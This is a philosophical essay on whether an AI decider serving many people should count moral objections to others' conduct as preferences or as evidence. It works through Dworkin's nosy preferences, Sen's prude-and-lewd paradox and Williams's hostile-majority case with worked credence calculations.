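# Moral objections to other people's conduct: evidence about right and wrong, or preferences to be satisfied?

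## Two ways to count a moral objection

People object on moral grounds to how others worship, eat, have sex and bring up their children, often when the conduct does them no harm. Anyone who makes decisions for a whole population has to settle how to count these objections. Philosophers and welfare economists have argued about this for decades. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on the values of the people they serve, now face the same question.

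Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, three live together as a married household, and 700 of the others think this is wrong and want it stopped. The 700 believe that marriage joins two people and that any other arrangement is wrong for anyone, anywhere. None of them complains of noise or neglected children. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything, serves all 1,000 adults and has to decide what to do with the objection.

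The system could treat the disapproval like a wish for a quieter street, adding the happiness the 700 would gain if the household broke up and subtracting what the three would lose. It could leave the neighbours' wishes out of the sum because the household is none of their business. Or it could assess whether the 700 are right to disapprove.

The 700 hold a moral conviction, a belief that something is right or wrong which the believer takes to be true for everyone and not a matter of taste. Under the welfare treatment, a conviction counts as a preference whose satisfaction makes the objector better off. Under the evidential treatment, it counts as testimony that raises or lowers the probability that the conduct is wrong.

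Most of the vocabulary for excluding a moral objection from the count comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who introduced it in a February 1976 essay on university admissions for The New York Review of Books. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities, while an external preference concerns the goods and opportunities that go to other people. In one of his examples, a community can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. A resident who wants to swim has a personal preference for the pool. A resident who never swims may still have an external preference for it, because he admires athletes or thinks the theatre is often immoral.

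A nosy preference is an external preference about a matter that is properly another person's own affair. The non-swimmer's vote against the theatre is external but not nosy, because the town is spending common money and he has a say in that. A wish that three neighbours live differently seems nosy, as does a wish that someone else not read a certain novel, the example at the centre of the economist Amartya Sen's paradox about liberty. To call a preference nosy, someone must first decide whose affair the matter is, and counting preferences can't settle that. In *Are All Preferences Nosy?*, Graham doubts that nosy preferences can be separated from the rest, arguing that the grounds for excluding them must include the consequences of acting on them, and that some of the features that make them objectionable are then found in every other preference too.

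### Three kinds of disagreement

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Pamela Robinson imagines an all-purpose "AI Decider" whose decisions affect people in morally significant ways, and asks what it should do when those people disagree. The answer depends largely on what they disagree about.

Alice and Bob both want to go to the cinema. Alice thinks it is open and Bob thinks it is closed. If the system cannot check, it can use their beliefs as evidence, set the probability that the cinema is open at, say, 0.5, and tell them to stay at home or find out more. If the system already knows that the cinema is closed, Alice's belief no longer counts as evidence, and the system has no obligation to her to suggest that they go there.

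Carla and Dan want to take a holiday together, but she wants to go cross-country skiing and he wants to go snorkelling. They agree on all the facts and need a compromise that both can accept. Evidence can't settle their disagreement, because there is no fact about which holiday is better. A system that booked the skiing on the ground that skiing is superior would be making a mistake.

Emma and Fred disagree about whether they should stop taking holidays and give the money to charity. Emma thinks that people with the means to help those in need have a strong obligation to do so, and Fred thinks there is no such obligation. Robinson stipulates that both would like equally to go on taking holidays, but only if it is morally permissible. Unlike Carla and Dan, who have different values, they already want the same thing, so they don't need a bargain between their wishes. They disagree about whether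 something is true, as Alice and Bob do, but they can't settle it by checking at the cinema. Fred might also fairly say that a decision about his own money needs his agreement, whatever the truth about charity. So it is not obvious whether their case calls for evidence or for compromise.

Researchers have proposed both, and Robinson adds another kind of answer, which she calls a moral solution. The system applies a moral theory, or some related principles, and largely ignores who holds which views. A designer could pick the theory she believes, though Robinson finds it hard to name anyone who recommends that. More often, researchers propose building on principles that people already share, such as human rights, or on those they would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own moral beliefs or position in society. These proposals work only as far as people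 agree, and people can disagree about what anyone would choose behind the veil.

A compromise solution uses the disagreement as input to a method for reaching a fair or acceptable decision, such as voting. Freedman and colleagues, whom Robinson cites, used another method. They asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority for a donated kidney, and combined the answers into weights for the algorithm that matches donors with patients. In an epistemic solution, the system uses the same sort of information as evidence about which moral claims are true. It might adjust the probabilities it assigns to rival moral theories, or look for a coherent moral view that keeps as many of people's judgements as possible. Robinson thinks the choice should depend on which design carries the least risk of serious moral error.

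The evidential treatment of the town's objection is clearly an epistemic solution. Excluding the objection as nosy is a moral solution, because the system applies a principle about whose business a household is and would reach the same result whether seven people objected or 997. The welfare treatment is harder to classify. It looks like compromise because it uses everybody's attitudes to add up gains and losses. But if the designer chose it because she accepts preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right decision is the one that best satisfies people's preferences overall, she is applying a moral theory she has picked, and Robinson classes that as a moral solution. A vote, by contrast, need not rest on any claim that winning makes the winners better off.

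Collecting people's moral opinions does not by itself settle whether a designer is treating them as evidence or as preferences. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) and constitutional AI (training a model to follow a written list of principles). They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morals, all three methods fail to give a controversial output either sufficient epistemic justification or political legitimacy. A designer who treats opinions as evidence needs that justification, and a compromise between preferences is hard to defend to the people who lost if it lacks legitimacy.

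### What gives an objection its weight

Kaplow and Shavell (2003) defend the welfare treatment in *Fairness Versus Welfare*. They argue that social policy should depend only on people's well-being, which they take to include anything people value. If someone feels better knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve, the analyst counts this "taste for fairness" as she would a taste for art or fine wine, giving it whatever weight the person does. They reason, with some force, that an analyst's own view of what people should value is a poor guide to what matters to them.

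Under this treatment, an objection enters the kind of sum that Dworkin described in The New York Review of Books. A preference's chance of success depends on how important it is to the person and how many others share it, compared with the intensity and number of competing preferences. Suppose each of the 700 would gain one unit of welfare from a ban and the household would lose 500 units in total. The ban would then produce a net gain of 200 units. If the 700 cared half as much, they would gain only 350 units, the ban would produce a net loss of 150, and the household would keep its home, even though nothing about living as three had changed.

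The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, objects that a utilitarian who counts moral and political beliefs this way becomes in part "a political pollster", who asks what others believe to be true when he should ask what is true. Chang does not call the position contradictory. Kaplow and Shavell can deny that fairness deserves any weight as a principle and still count people's taste for it. But their position is awkward, because they may then have to make some people worse off in their own lives to satisfy others whose theory they consider false.

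It is also unclear whose good the sum measures. Suppose that Emma and Fred skip their holiday and Emma gives her share of the money away. If satisfying a moral preference always benefits the person who has it, Emma may have given up nothing, and no one can knowingly sacrifice their own good for a moral reason. Kornhauser (2003), in *Preference, Well-Being, and Morality in Social Decisions*, calls the underlying approach a "strategy of incorporation", because the analyst counts every concern that motivates a person, including justice, among her preferences. He argues that it creates difficulties for anyone who evaluates policy by welfare alone. A defender can reply that guilt would have spoiled Emma's holiday. Perhaps it would, but then the sum should count her guilt, and it still leaves out her belief about what she owes to strangers.

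The same words can express either sort of objection. In 1979 a British committee on obscenity and film censorship recommended a complete ban on live sex shows, partly because the voyeurism seemed especially degrading to audience and performers. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin pointed out that the committee might have meant either that many people believe such shows are degrading and suffer from knowing that they go on, or that the shows are in fact degrading. The committee could not consistently rely on the suffering, since it had said elsewhere that coercing people because others are upset by the mere thought of their actions would leave no substantive liberty. Dworkin therefore took the argument to rest on actual degradation, and found it weak because the shows would be so rare and expensive that they could do little to the wider culture. That kind of reply can answer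 a claim about damage to the culture, but not an honest report of distress.

Under the evidential treatment, the superintelligence has to work out how far each objection should move its credence, its degree of belief between 0 and 1, that living as three is wrong. It is morally uncertain, meaning that it is unsure which moral claims or theories are true. In *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, Sepielli (2018) considers whether people ought to treat moral uncertainty more or less as they treat uncertainty about ordinary facts, and discusses the worry that moral claims may not have probabilities between 0 and 1 at all. In the town, how long such households last is an ordinary fact. Even if the system learned every fact of that kind, it would still be an open question whether three people who harm nobody do wrong by living together. An objection may depend on both factual and moral beliefs.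 If a resident objects only because he wrongly believes that such households always end in violence, the system can correct for his mistake and discount the objection.

If objections count as evidence, their weight depends on how reliable the objectors are and how independently they judge. Suppose that the system starts at a credence of 0.5 that the conduct is wrong, and that each resident judges such questions correctly six times in ten, whichever answer is true. One objection moves the credence to 0.6. Ten objections from people who reached their views separately move it to about 0.98. If the ten merely repeat a preacher who is himself right six times in ten, their objections count as one, and the credence should stay at 0.6. Additional objectors add weight only to the extent that they judge for themselves. An objector who is right only half the time should not change the credence at all.

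A resident might find the household revolting but admit that it does nothing wrong. Her revulsion would count heavily against the household in the welfare sum, but her opinion would be evidence in its favour. Her brother might think the arrangement wrong but not mind if it went on forever. His opinion would add nothing to the welfare sum, but as evidence it would count as much as that of an equally good judge who loses sleep over the arrangement.

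It is unclear how the system would learn that anyone is right six times in ten. With cinemas, it could keep a record of who was right. Robinson points out that everyone can agree on what counts as good evidence in simple factual disputes, but often not in moral ones. She is also wary of extending the "wisdom of the crowd" to morals. If finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, counting opinions would produce a folk morality about as accurate as folk physics. The figure of six in ten is an assumption, and whoever supplies such a figure has a large influence on the result.

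Even a credence of 0.98 that some conduct is wrong would not settle whether it should be prevented. To conclude that, the system also needs an enforcement premise, the claim that interference is justified. Dworkin began his discussion of pornography with this gap. He supposed that the majority is correct that publishing and consuming it is wrong, and asked whether people should nevertheless have the legal right to do so.

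The evidential treatment also assumes that there are moral facts for convictions to be right or wrong about. Robinson uses "moral fact" to mean only a moral truth, so this assumption rules out the error theory, on which no moral claim is true, but does not require morality to be independent of what people think and do. A cultural relativist, who holds that a culture's practices fix what is right within it, can still use the evidential treatment inside the town, where all 1,000 people may share a culture and some of them may misjudge what it permits. But the relativist may find no disagreement to learn from between the town and a distant country with other customs, because each group's claims are true of its own culture. If there are no moral truths, the convictions of the 700 are not evidence of any, and Robinson allows that compromise solutions may then be the only ones that make sense.

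## Sen's prude and lewd: objections read as judgements

Counting objections is difficult even in a society of two people with one book. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, used such a society to show that two principles most people find hard to reject can contradict each other.

One principle is that everyone should have the final say over some matters in their own life. Sen's example is whether you sleep on your back or on your belly, which society should leave to you "even if a majority of the community is nosey enough" to mind. The other is the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if everybody prefers one option to another, society should rank that option higher too.

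The two people are a prude and a lewd, and the book is *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's novel about an affair, which British prosecutors tried to suppress as obscene in 1960. There is only one copy, which leaves three options:

- a: the prude reads it
- b: the lewd reads it
- c: nobody reads it

The prude would most like nobody to read the book (c), but he would rather read it himself (a) than let the lewd read it (b). The lewd would most like the prude to read it (a), would next prefer to read it himself (b), and would least like it to go unread (c).

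Sen asks very little in the name of liberty. At least two people must each have one pair of options, differing only in a personal matter, which society ranks as they do. Here the lewd decides between b and c, because they differ only in whether he reads, and the prude decides between a and c for the same reason. Three steps then lead to a contradiction:

1. The lewd prefers b to c, and the choice is his, so b is better than c.
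2. The prude prefers c to a, and the choice is his, so c is better than a.
3. Both men prefer a to b, so by the Pareto principle a is better than b.

The ranking is circular, so whichever option a planner picks, another ranks higher. If nobody is reading the book, the lewd has a right to take it. Once he has it, both men would rather the prude had it. If the prude has it, he has a right to put it down, which leaves nobody reading it, as at the start.

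The same conflict can arise without a shared copy. Suppose one person has the final say between w and x, and another between y and z, on unrelated matters. The first prefers w to x, the second prefers y to z, and both prefer x to y and z to w. Liberty puts w above x and y above z, the Pareto principle puts x above y and z above w, and the ranking is circular again. So no method that must work for every possible combination of preferences can guarantee both principles. Both are easy to satisfy when people care only about their own affairs. If neither man had cared what the other read, b would have suited them both.

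### Why the motive matters

A ranking doesn't show the reasons behind it, and writers who tell the story supply different ones. In Sen's version, the prude does not want to expose the gullible lewd to Lawrence's influence, and the lewd delights in the thought that the prude may have to read Lawrence. In Chang's, the thought of the lewd enjoying himself distresses the prude, and the lewd looks forward to the prude's discomfort. In Econlib's, the lewd hopes that, if he must read the book himself, it will give him ideas for his love life. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a book in which the lewd wants to corrupt the prude even more than he wants to enjoy his own corruption, while the prude thinks it less dangerous to read the novel himself.

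A prude who thinks the novel would corrupt the lewd man has an opinion that can be right or wrong. If he is only upset by the thought of the lewd man reading it, he is reporting a fact about himself. He ranks the options c, a, b in both cases, and the three steps of the argument are equally valid.

Sen came to think that motives like these should affect what society does. In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), which Chang quotes at length, he objected to using the Pareto principle mechanically, whatever the context. But he granted that there is something "very central" in the idea that a community cannot reject preferences all its members share.

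Sen gave his reasons in two 1979 papers. *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements* compares two ways of making a poorer person better off at a richer person's expense. In one, an egalitarian government redistributes some of the richer person's wealth. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one, which the poorer person enjoys. Sen stipulates that each person is as well off in one case as in the other, so anyone who judges only by how well off people are must treat the cases alike. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, he questions whether the pleasure of torturing someone should count as much as the pleasure of food, shelter or personal liberty. The Pareto principle also ignores people's motives, but only where everyone's rankings agree.

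Sen's own solution to the paradox relied on people being liberal. A liberal person, in his sense, asks society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with what others want in their own protected spheres. A liberal prude would not ask society to count his preference for a over b, because it conflicts with his own right to leave the book alone and the lewd's right to read it, taken together. Without a shared preference to count, the Pareto principle would not rank a above b, and b would be chosen.

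This remedy works for preferences, because people can choose not to press them, but it doesn't work for evidence. A prude who says it is wrong for the lewd to read the book, and then asks the system to ignore his opinion, has still told it what he believes.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The two men agree that a is better than b, but for opposite reasons. The prude wants to keep the book away from the lewd, and the lewd wants the prude to read it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement spurious and argues that anyone deciding for society has no obligation to follow it.

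Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring so many goods and visitors that a way of life they consider backward will disappear. The rest love that way of life and expect only a little traffic, which will make things slightly more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but those who love the old ways would oppose it if they expected heavy traffic. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary of the economist, gives a blunter case, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

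In a variant closer to Sen's story, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and bring the poor more convenience. The "cynics" want the old way of life gone, but would prefer to keep the poor as they are, since the poor would demand more say in politics if they were better off. The "sentimentalists" want the convenience but regret the loss of the old ways. Both groups favour the bridge, each accepting the result it dislikes to get the one it wants. Mongin holds that an observer cannot endorse the bridge without siding with one group's reasons, and the Pareto principle gives him no way to choose between them. The observer need not oppose the bridge either, since he may side with one of the groups.

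Mongin leaves Sen's paradox aside, but the prude and the lewd resemble his cynics and sentimentalists. The prude would put up with reading the book to keep it from the lewd, and the lewd would give it up to get the prude to read it.

A morally uncertain observer can arbitrate where Mongin's observer can't, because she can assign a credence to each side's reasons. But if she considers only the two men's moral views, her credences don't affect the choice between a and b, because a is better than b on both views.

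She should be less confident than this makes her sound. One man thinks it would be a good thing for the prude to read the book and the other doesn't, and they split the same way over whether the lewd should read it. If they are equally reliable, their answers cancel, and she learns nothing about either question. Her confidence that a is better than b comes from assuming that one of them must be entirely right.

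In another of Mongin's examples, an observer should reverse a unanimous opinion. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. The observer sees neither draw, and asks each person privately how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and answers 0.1. If both answer 0.1, an observer who averages their opinions will too. But each would give that answer only after drawing a white ball, so both drew white and the number is certainly even. An observer who treats opinions as evidence has to work out what led people to them. This is easy with the urn, but it is hard to say what the prude or the lewd has seen that would correspond to a white ball.

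Sen's contradiction also remains when people submit judgements instead of preferences. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2004) prove a similar result for groups that accept or reject propositions. Some members have the right to settle certain propositions for the group, either because they are experts or because the matter particularly affects them. Under plausible conditions, giving such rights to two or more people or subgroups is inconsistent with the rule that the group accepts whatever all its members accept.

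For example, each man might have his own copy of the novel. The lewd thinks both should read it, and the prude thinks neither should. Both accept that if the lewd reads it, the prude should too. The prude's reason is that he would then know what the lewd has been exposed to. If each man decides whether he reads his own copy, the lewd reads and the prude does not, contrary to what they both accepted. Mongin (2008) discusses a related impossibility in the theory of how groups combine logically connected judgements. He blames it on the requirement to preserve unanimity and likens it to spurious unanimity.

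### Weighing the rankings as testimony

Suppose both men are sincere. The prude believes that nobody should read the book, and that it would harm the lewd more than the prude. The lewd believes that people ought to read such books, and that the prude needs to more than he does. The system also considers a theory of personal liberty, on which what matters is that each man decides what he himself reads. The table gives illustrative values on a scale that the three theories are assumed to share.

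| Theory | a: the prude reads | b: the lewd reads | c: nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude's | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| The lewd's | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Personal liberty | 0 | 10 | 3 |

On the liberty theory, b is best because it respects each man's choice about whether he himself reads the book. Option c overrides the lewd's choice, and a overrides both men's. The system scores each option by its expected choiceworthiness, multiplying the option's value on each theory by the credence in that theory and adding the results.

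Suppose the system gives the liberty theory no credence and splits its credence equally between the two men's theories. Then a scores 7, b scores 3 and c scores 5, so the best outcome is for the prude to read. If the two men's numbers were units of welfare, adding them would give 14, 6 and 10, the same ranking. With these values, treating the objections as evidence gives the prude no more protection than treating them as preferences.

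Option a scores 4 points more than b on both men's theories, so b can't win however credence is split between the theories. If credence in the prude's theory is above 5/8, c wins instead of a.

Now let t be the credence in the liberty theory, with the remaining credence split equally between the two men's theories. The scores are:

- a: 7 − 7t
- b: 3 + 7t
- c: 5 − 2t

Option b scores higher than c when t is above 2/9, and higher than a when t is above 2/7, or about 0.29. So the lewd gets to read the book only if the system's credence in the liberty theory is above 2/7. At a credence of 0.2, options a, b and c score 5.6, 4.4 and 4.6, so the prude has to read it. At 0.3, they score 4.9, 5.1 and 4.4, so the lewd reads it.

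Even a credence of 0.3 in liberty may not be enough if most of the remaining credence is in the prude's theory. With 0.5 in the prude's theory, 0.2 in the lewd's and 0.3 in liberty, the scores are 4, 4.2 and 5.9, and the highest score is for nobody reading the book.

These rankings can't be circular, because every option has a single score. But the system still has to violate one of Sen's two principles, so it does not refute his theorem. With the equal split, it violates liberty when t is below 2/7. Above 2/7, it violates the Pareto principle, because it lets the lewd read although both men would rather the prude did.

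If outcome a scores highest, that shows only that it would be best if the prude read the book. He would still rather not read it, so a system would have to make him read it to bring about a. Justifying that requires the enforcement premise, which the sum does not supply unless one of the theories takes account of how an outcome comes about.

### If the lewd is only amused

In Sen's example, the lewd's first choice is that the prude read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, because he enjoys the thought of the prude having to do so. His enjoyment is not evidence that the prude ought to read the book.

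Suppose first that the lewd's whole ranking expresses amusement and appetite, so the system drops his theory and divides its credence between liberty, with credence t, and the prude's theory. The scores become 4 − 4t for a, 10t for b and 10 − 7t for c. Option c beats a at every value of t, so the prude never has to read the book. But the lewd now gets it only if t is above 10/17, or about 0.59. At a credence of 0.5, b scores 5 and c scores 6.5, so nobody reads the book, whereas the lewd would have had it if the system had treated his teasing as a moral view.

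Perhaps only the lewd's preference for a over b is a joke, and he sincerely believes that somebody, no matter who, should read the book. That belief gets the values 6, 6 and 0 for a, b and c. With the remaining credence again split equally, a scores 5 − 5t, while b and c still score 3 + 7t and 5 − 2t. Option a never beats c, and ties with it only when the liberty theory has no credence. The lewd gets the book whenever t is above 2/9, down from 2/7 when the joke was counted as a sincere belief.

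Removing the amusement therefore always protects the prude, but how this affects the lewd depends on whether he also has an opinion. The welfare treatment counts his amusement in full as a reason for the prude to read either way. If the system has some credence in utilitarianism, the evidential treatment also counts the lewd's pleasure as a good consequence on that theory, and the prude's discomfort as a bad one. But it does not count the pleasure as evidence that the lewd's wish is right.

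The system then has to distinguish sincere moral views from other wishes, and the lewd has an incentive to present his joke as a principle. The prude's motive needs the same scrutiny. If he only feels distress, as in Chang's version, and the lewd is only amused, neither ranking is testimony about right and wrong. Liberty is then the only theory left in the example, so the lewd reads the book.

### Liberty as a hypothesis and as a constraint

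How you sleep is yours to decide, so if a majority insists that you sleep on your back, you can reasonably object that its wish is nosy, however much happier the majority would be if it got its way. The same objection works poorly against a belief. If the prude believes that the novel corrupts its readers, telling him to mind his own business does not show that he is mistaken.

The evidential treatment therefore gives the system no reason to discard the prude's opinion as nosy. But the claim behind that charge, that people should decide such things for themselves, is also a moral claim, so the system gives it a credence too. Sen's theorem requires every acceptable ranking to respect liberty, while the three-theory sum treats liberty as one hypothesis among others. With a credence of 0.3 in liberty, the lewd gets the book only because 0.3 is more than 2/7.

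Many people who care about rights would say this is the wrong kind of reason for letting a man read a novel, because his freedom should not depend on how many persuasive prudes the system meets. Giving the liberty theory larger numbers only moves the threshold. If option b were worth 100 on that theory instead of 10, the lewd would get to read at any credence above 1/26, but option a would still be best at lower credences.

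Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which Chang quotes, gives a different account of rights. People first fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and a social ranking then chooses only among the remaining options. The prude declines to read, which rules out a, and the lewd takes the book, which rules out c, so there is nothing left to rank. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, likewise argues that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading characterisation of liberty, and counts Nozick among those who had said so earlier. A system built this way could still weigh moral theories by credence, but only to choose among the options that people's own decisions left open.

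Rights of this kind also allow a bargain. Under the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1974 proposal, which Chang defends, the prude could agree to read the book and the lewd could agree not to. They would then have consented to a, which both prefer to b. Sen replied that the lewd could not make sure that the prude read it, and that either man might be a convinced libertarian who saw no moral gain in the trade. Chang answers that a bargain can be worth having even if it is hard to enforce, and that a man who refuses it on principle does not prefer a to b, all things considered.

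As it stands, the three-theory sum gives a the same total whether the prude agreed to read the book or was forced to. The liberty theory's value of 0 for a is based on the assumption that he reads it against his will. If he had freely agreed, that value should be much higher.

A defender of fixed rights can fix liberty in advance, while treating every other moral claim as uncertain, without claiming to be certain about liberty. A court can refuse to hear a confession that the police beat out of a suspect, even if it is probably true, because the rule against such confessions limits what the state may do to people. Similarly, a rule that the lewd decides what he reads can hold even when the prude is probably right about the book.

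Fixing rights in advance is also risky, because somebody has to decide where they end. Reading a novel seems to concern only the reader, but it would also concern the neighbours if the novel made its readers violent. A designer who sets these limits before hearing any testimony has adopted what Robinson calls a moral solution, and if she sets them wrongly, later testimony can't change them. Even where the lewd's right is fixed, the system can pass the prude's opinion on to the lewd, who may find it convincing and put the book down.

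## The hostile majority: leaving disapproval out of the welfare sum

The combined displeasure of a million people can outweigh far more than one person's. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society with a racial minority that does the other citizens no particular harm and may do them a little good. The other citizens are so prejudiced that they dislike seeing the group or even knowing that it is there. Campaigns to change their minds would be slow and would probably fail. Some citizens propose removing the minority, and Williams thought a utilitarian calculation "might well end up favouring this step", especially if the minority were small and the prejudice severe.

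Suppose the minority has 100 members and each would lose 1,000 units of welfare if driven out, a total of 100,000 units. Each prejudiced citizen would gain one unit. If there are 50,000 such citizens, removal produces a net loss of 50,000 units and the minority stays. If there are a million equally hostile citizens, removal produces a net gain of 900,000 units and the minority must leave.

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Chang quotes, accepted the principle behind this sum. He thought it would be right to satisfy a Nazi's desire not to have Jews around if that desire were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering that removing them would cause. But he called such examples "fantastic cases" and thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. He did not expect ordinary moral principles to give reliable answers about highly unusual situations, because they have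 to be simple enough to teach and to use under stress.

Chang answers that the example doesn't need intense desires, because a critic can raise the number of Nazis and lower the number of Jews until the gains exceed the losses. In the example above, that happens once the prejudiced citizens outnumber the minority by more than 1,000 to 1. Hare thought that the necessary ratio would also border on fantasy. Chang is less sure, given the ethnic hatreds in the world, and adds that Hare has shown only that ordinary intuitions about this case might be mistaken.

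Hare also suggested that it is better for institutions to discourage harmful desires, in the hope that people will soon lose them. That may be good policy, but as Chang says, it makes the wrongness of genocide depend on whether prejudices can change, and in Williams's example they hardly can.

The same question arises in much less extreme cases, where prejudice only has to tip the balance. Chang asks whether satisfying racist preferences should count in favour of segregation, or satisfying xenophobic ones in favour of immigration controls. He cites *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court said that the law could not give effect to private biases, even if it might be unable to reach them.

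Chang points out that counting prejudice at a reduced rate doesn't solve the problem. Only a weight of zero protects the minority from a majority of any size. If each prejudiced citizen's gain counts for a hundredth of a unit, a million of them gain 10,000 units, which is too little to justify removing the minority, but twenty million gain 200,000, which is enough.

### Which preferences to leave out

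The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom Chang also quotes, calls this "laundering preferences". A planner applies "input filters", which exclude certain kinds of desire before the adding up begins. She needs a reason for each exclusion, or she could filter out any preference that led to a result she disliked. Goodin looks for the reason in the decision procedure itself. Someone who decides by adding up everybody's preferences does so for a purpose, and that purpose may rule out certain preferences.

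John Stuart Mill proposed an early filter in *On Liberty* (1859). He described a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, retorts that they disregard his by persisting in their "abominable worship". Mill denied that a person's feeling for his own opinion is on a par with the feeling of someone offended that he holds it. He compared the two to an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it.

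The purse comparison works because everyone agrees who owns the purse. To show that a man's worship is his own in the same way, Mill needed his general principle that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. But a bigot can reply that the worship harms him by distressing him. Dworkin argued that if harm includes mental distress, the principle is too weak to be useful, since anything a democracy is likely to make a crime will distress somebody. So nobody can use Mill's principle to decide which distress to leave out of the welfare sum, because they would have to decide that before applying it.

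According to Chang, the economist and utilitarian John Harsanyi excluded preferences motivated by "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" because he thought that utilitarian obligations rest on general goodwill towards other people. Goodwill towards one person, however strong, can't oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi wrote that a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

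This filter would exclude the torturer's pleasure in Sen's example, and probably the hatred in Williams's. It would not exclude the 700 neighbours' objection to the household of three. The neighbours may bear the household no ill will, and may sincerely think that all three would live better lives apart. The legal scholar Larry Alexander, whom Chang cites, similarly argues that someone can believe that heterosexuality is the only proper form of sexuality without believing that anybody has less moral worth than anybody else.

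Dworkin's filter does exclude the neighbours' disapproval, because it excludes every external preference. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), which Chang quotes, he called a utilitarianism that counts only personal preferences "the only defensible form of utilitarianism". A white applicant might favour a law school that excludes black students because it improves his own chances, or because he holds black people in contempt. Dworkin would count the first preference, which is personal, but not the second, which is external. Harsanyi later came to exclude all external preferences too, including kind ones.

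A filter this wide also removes preferences that most people would want to keep. For example, an ascetic consumes little so that others can have more. Dworkin held that such a preference depends on an external one and should not count either. Chang replies that a planner who ignored it would see the ascetic's frugality as a mistake and have a reason to make him consume more. He also notes Kaplow and Shavell's example of an opera singer who would not perform for the money alone but does so because she enjoys pleasing an audience. If her enjoyment doesn't count, the planner should stop her performing.

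Williams saw the same danger. People build their lives around causes, such as abolishing chemical and biological weapons, or around a hatred of cruelty. He wrote in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* that a utilitarian who leaves out every project that refers to other people's interests has little left to satisfy except "frankly egoistic" desires.

Chang would count people's moral views where they shape their own lives and exclude them where they concern how others live. The neighbours' belief about marriage would count when they choose whom to marry, but not when they try to break up somebody else's household. This is much more plausible than excluding their moral views in both cases. But it relies on a distinction between a person's own affairs and other people's, which the neighbours dispute.

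### Double counting or undercounting

Dworkin originally excluded external preferences because, he argued, counting them is "a form of double counting". His 1981 essay on pornography gives the example of a woman called Sarah, whom many people love and whose preferences they want to count for twice as much as anybody else's. A constitution that gave her preferences double weight would be plainly unequal. Dworkin argued that a constitution that weighs everyone's preferences equally can have the same effect if it includes the preferences of the people who love Sarah.

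Suppose Sarah and a stranger both want the last place on a course, and each would gain 10 units from it. Ten people who love Sarah would each gain one unit if she got it. The sum is then 20 for Sarah and 10 for the stranger, the same as if the constitution had given her preference double weight.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already rejected the charge of double counting in *Between Utility and Rights*, a 1979 essay reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992). When a non-swimmer supports a swimming pool for his neighbour's benefit, the sum includes the swimmer's preference once and the non-swimmer's once. Leaving out the non-swimmer's preference would be "undercounting", and would fail to treat him as an equal. Hart added that a hostile preference doesn't support anyone else's personal preference, so it can't count one twice. The term "double counting" therefore fits hostile preferences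 worst, although those were the cases for which Dworkin most needed it.

Dworkin replied that preferences are not like votes. Someone who votes for Sarah has used up his vote and could fairly complain if officials discarded it, whereas someone who tells a utilitarian planner that he wants Sarah to succeed still has all his wishes for himself in the sum, so his wish for her is extra. That is true, but a man who wants to swim and also wants to see plays has two wishes in the sum, and nobody calls the second one double counting. Dworkin said that the phrase "double counting" was meant to summarise his argument, not to make it. Hart was right to reject the charge, because, as Chang says, counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided on other grounds that they should not count.

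Hart also denied that defeat by other people's external preferences is an insult. The message to the losers need not be that they are inferior; it may be "You and your supporters are too few", with the implied advice to find more. He pointed to the 1967 English reform that relaxed the law against homosexual acts. Heterosexual liberals, who had nothing to gain personally, may well have been decisive. Hart asked, in effect, whether their external preferences corrupted this decision too, if such preferences corrupt decisions at all.

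Dworkin answered that the reformers had argued that the law was unjust, not that it should change because many people wanted it to. Their argument would have been just as good if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed, though Parliament would not then have acted on it. He thought citizens should vote for what they believe to be just, but he rejected counting the popularity of a belief as part of the case for it. When a majority's disgust defeats such a reform, he added, a minority loses its freedom because others already despise how it lives.

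This reply rules out counting the liberals' convictions in the welfare sum, just as it rules out counting their opponents'. It still allows agreement to be used as evidence. A law isn't unjust because many people think it is, but if they judged separately, their agreement may be a sign that the law is unjust.

Hart thought that if a preference is objectionable, it is because of its content, for instance because it denies people liberty or respect, and not because it concerns others. Both his view and Dworkin's best argument require a planner to examine what the objectors think before she knows whether to count their preference.

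### The Nazi's preference as a false theory

A Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, simply because of who they are. A utilitarian may think she can be neutral about this. She doesn't accept his theory, but she counts the disappointment he will feel if the government ignores it, just as she would count anyone else's.

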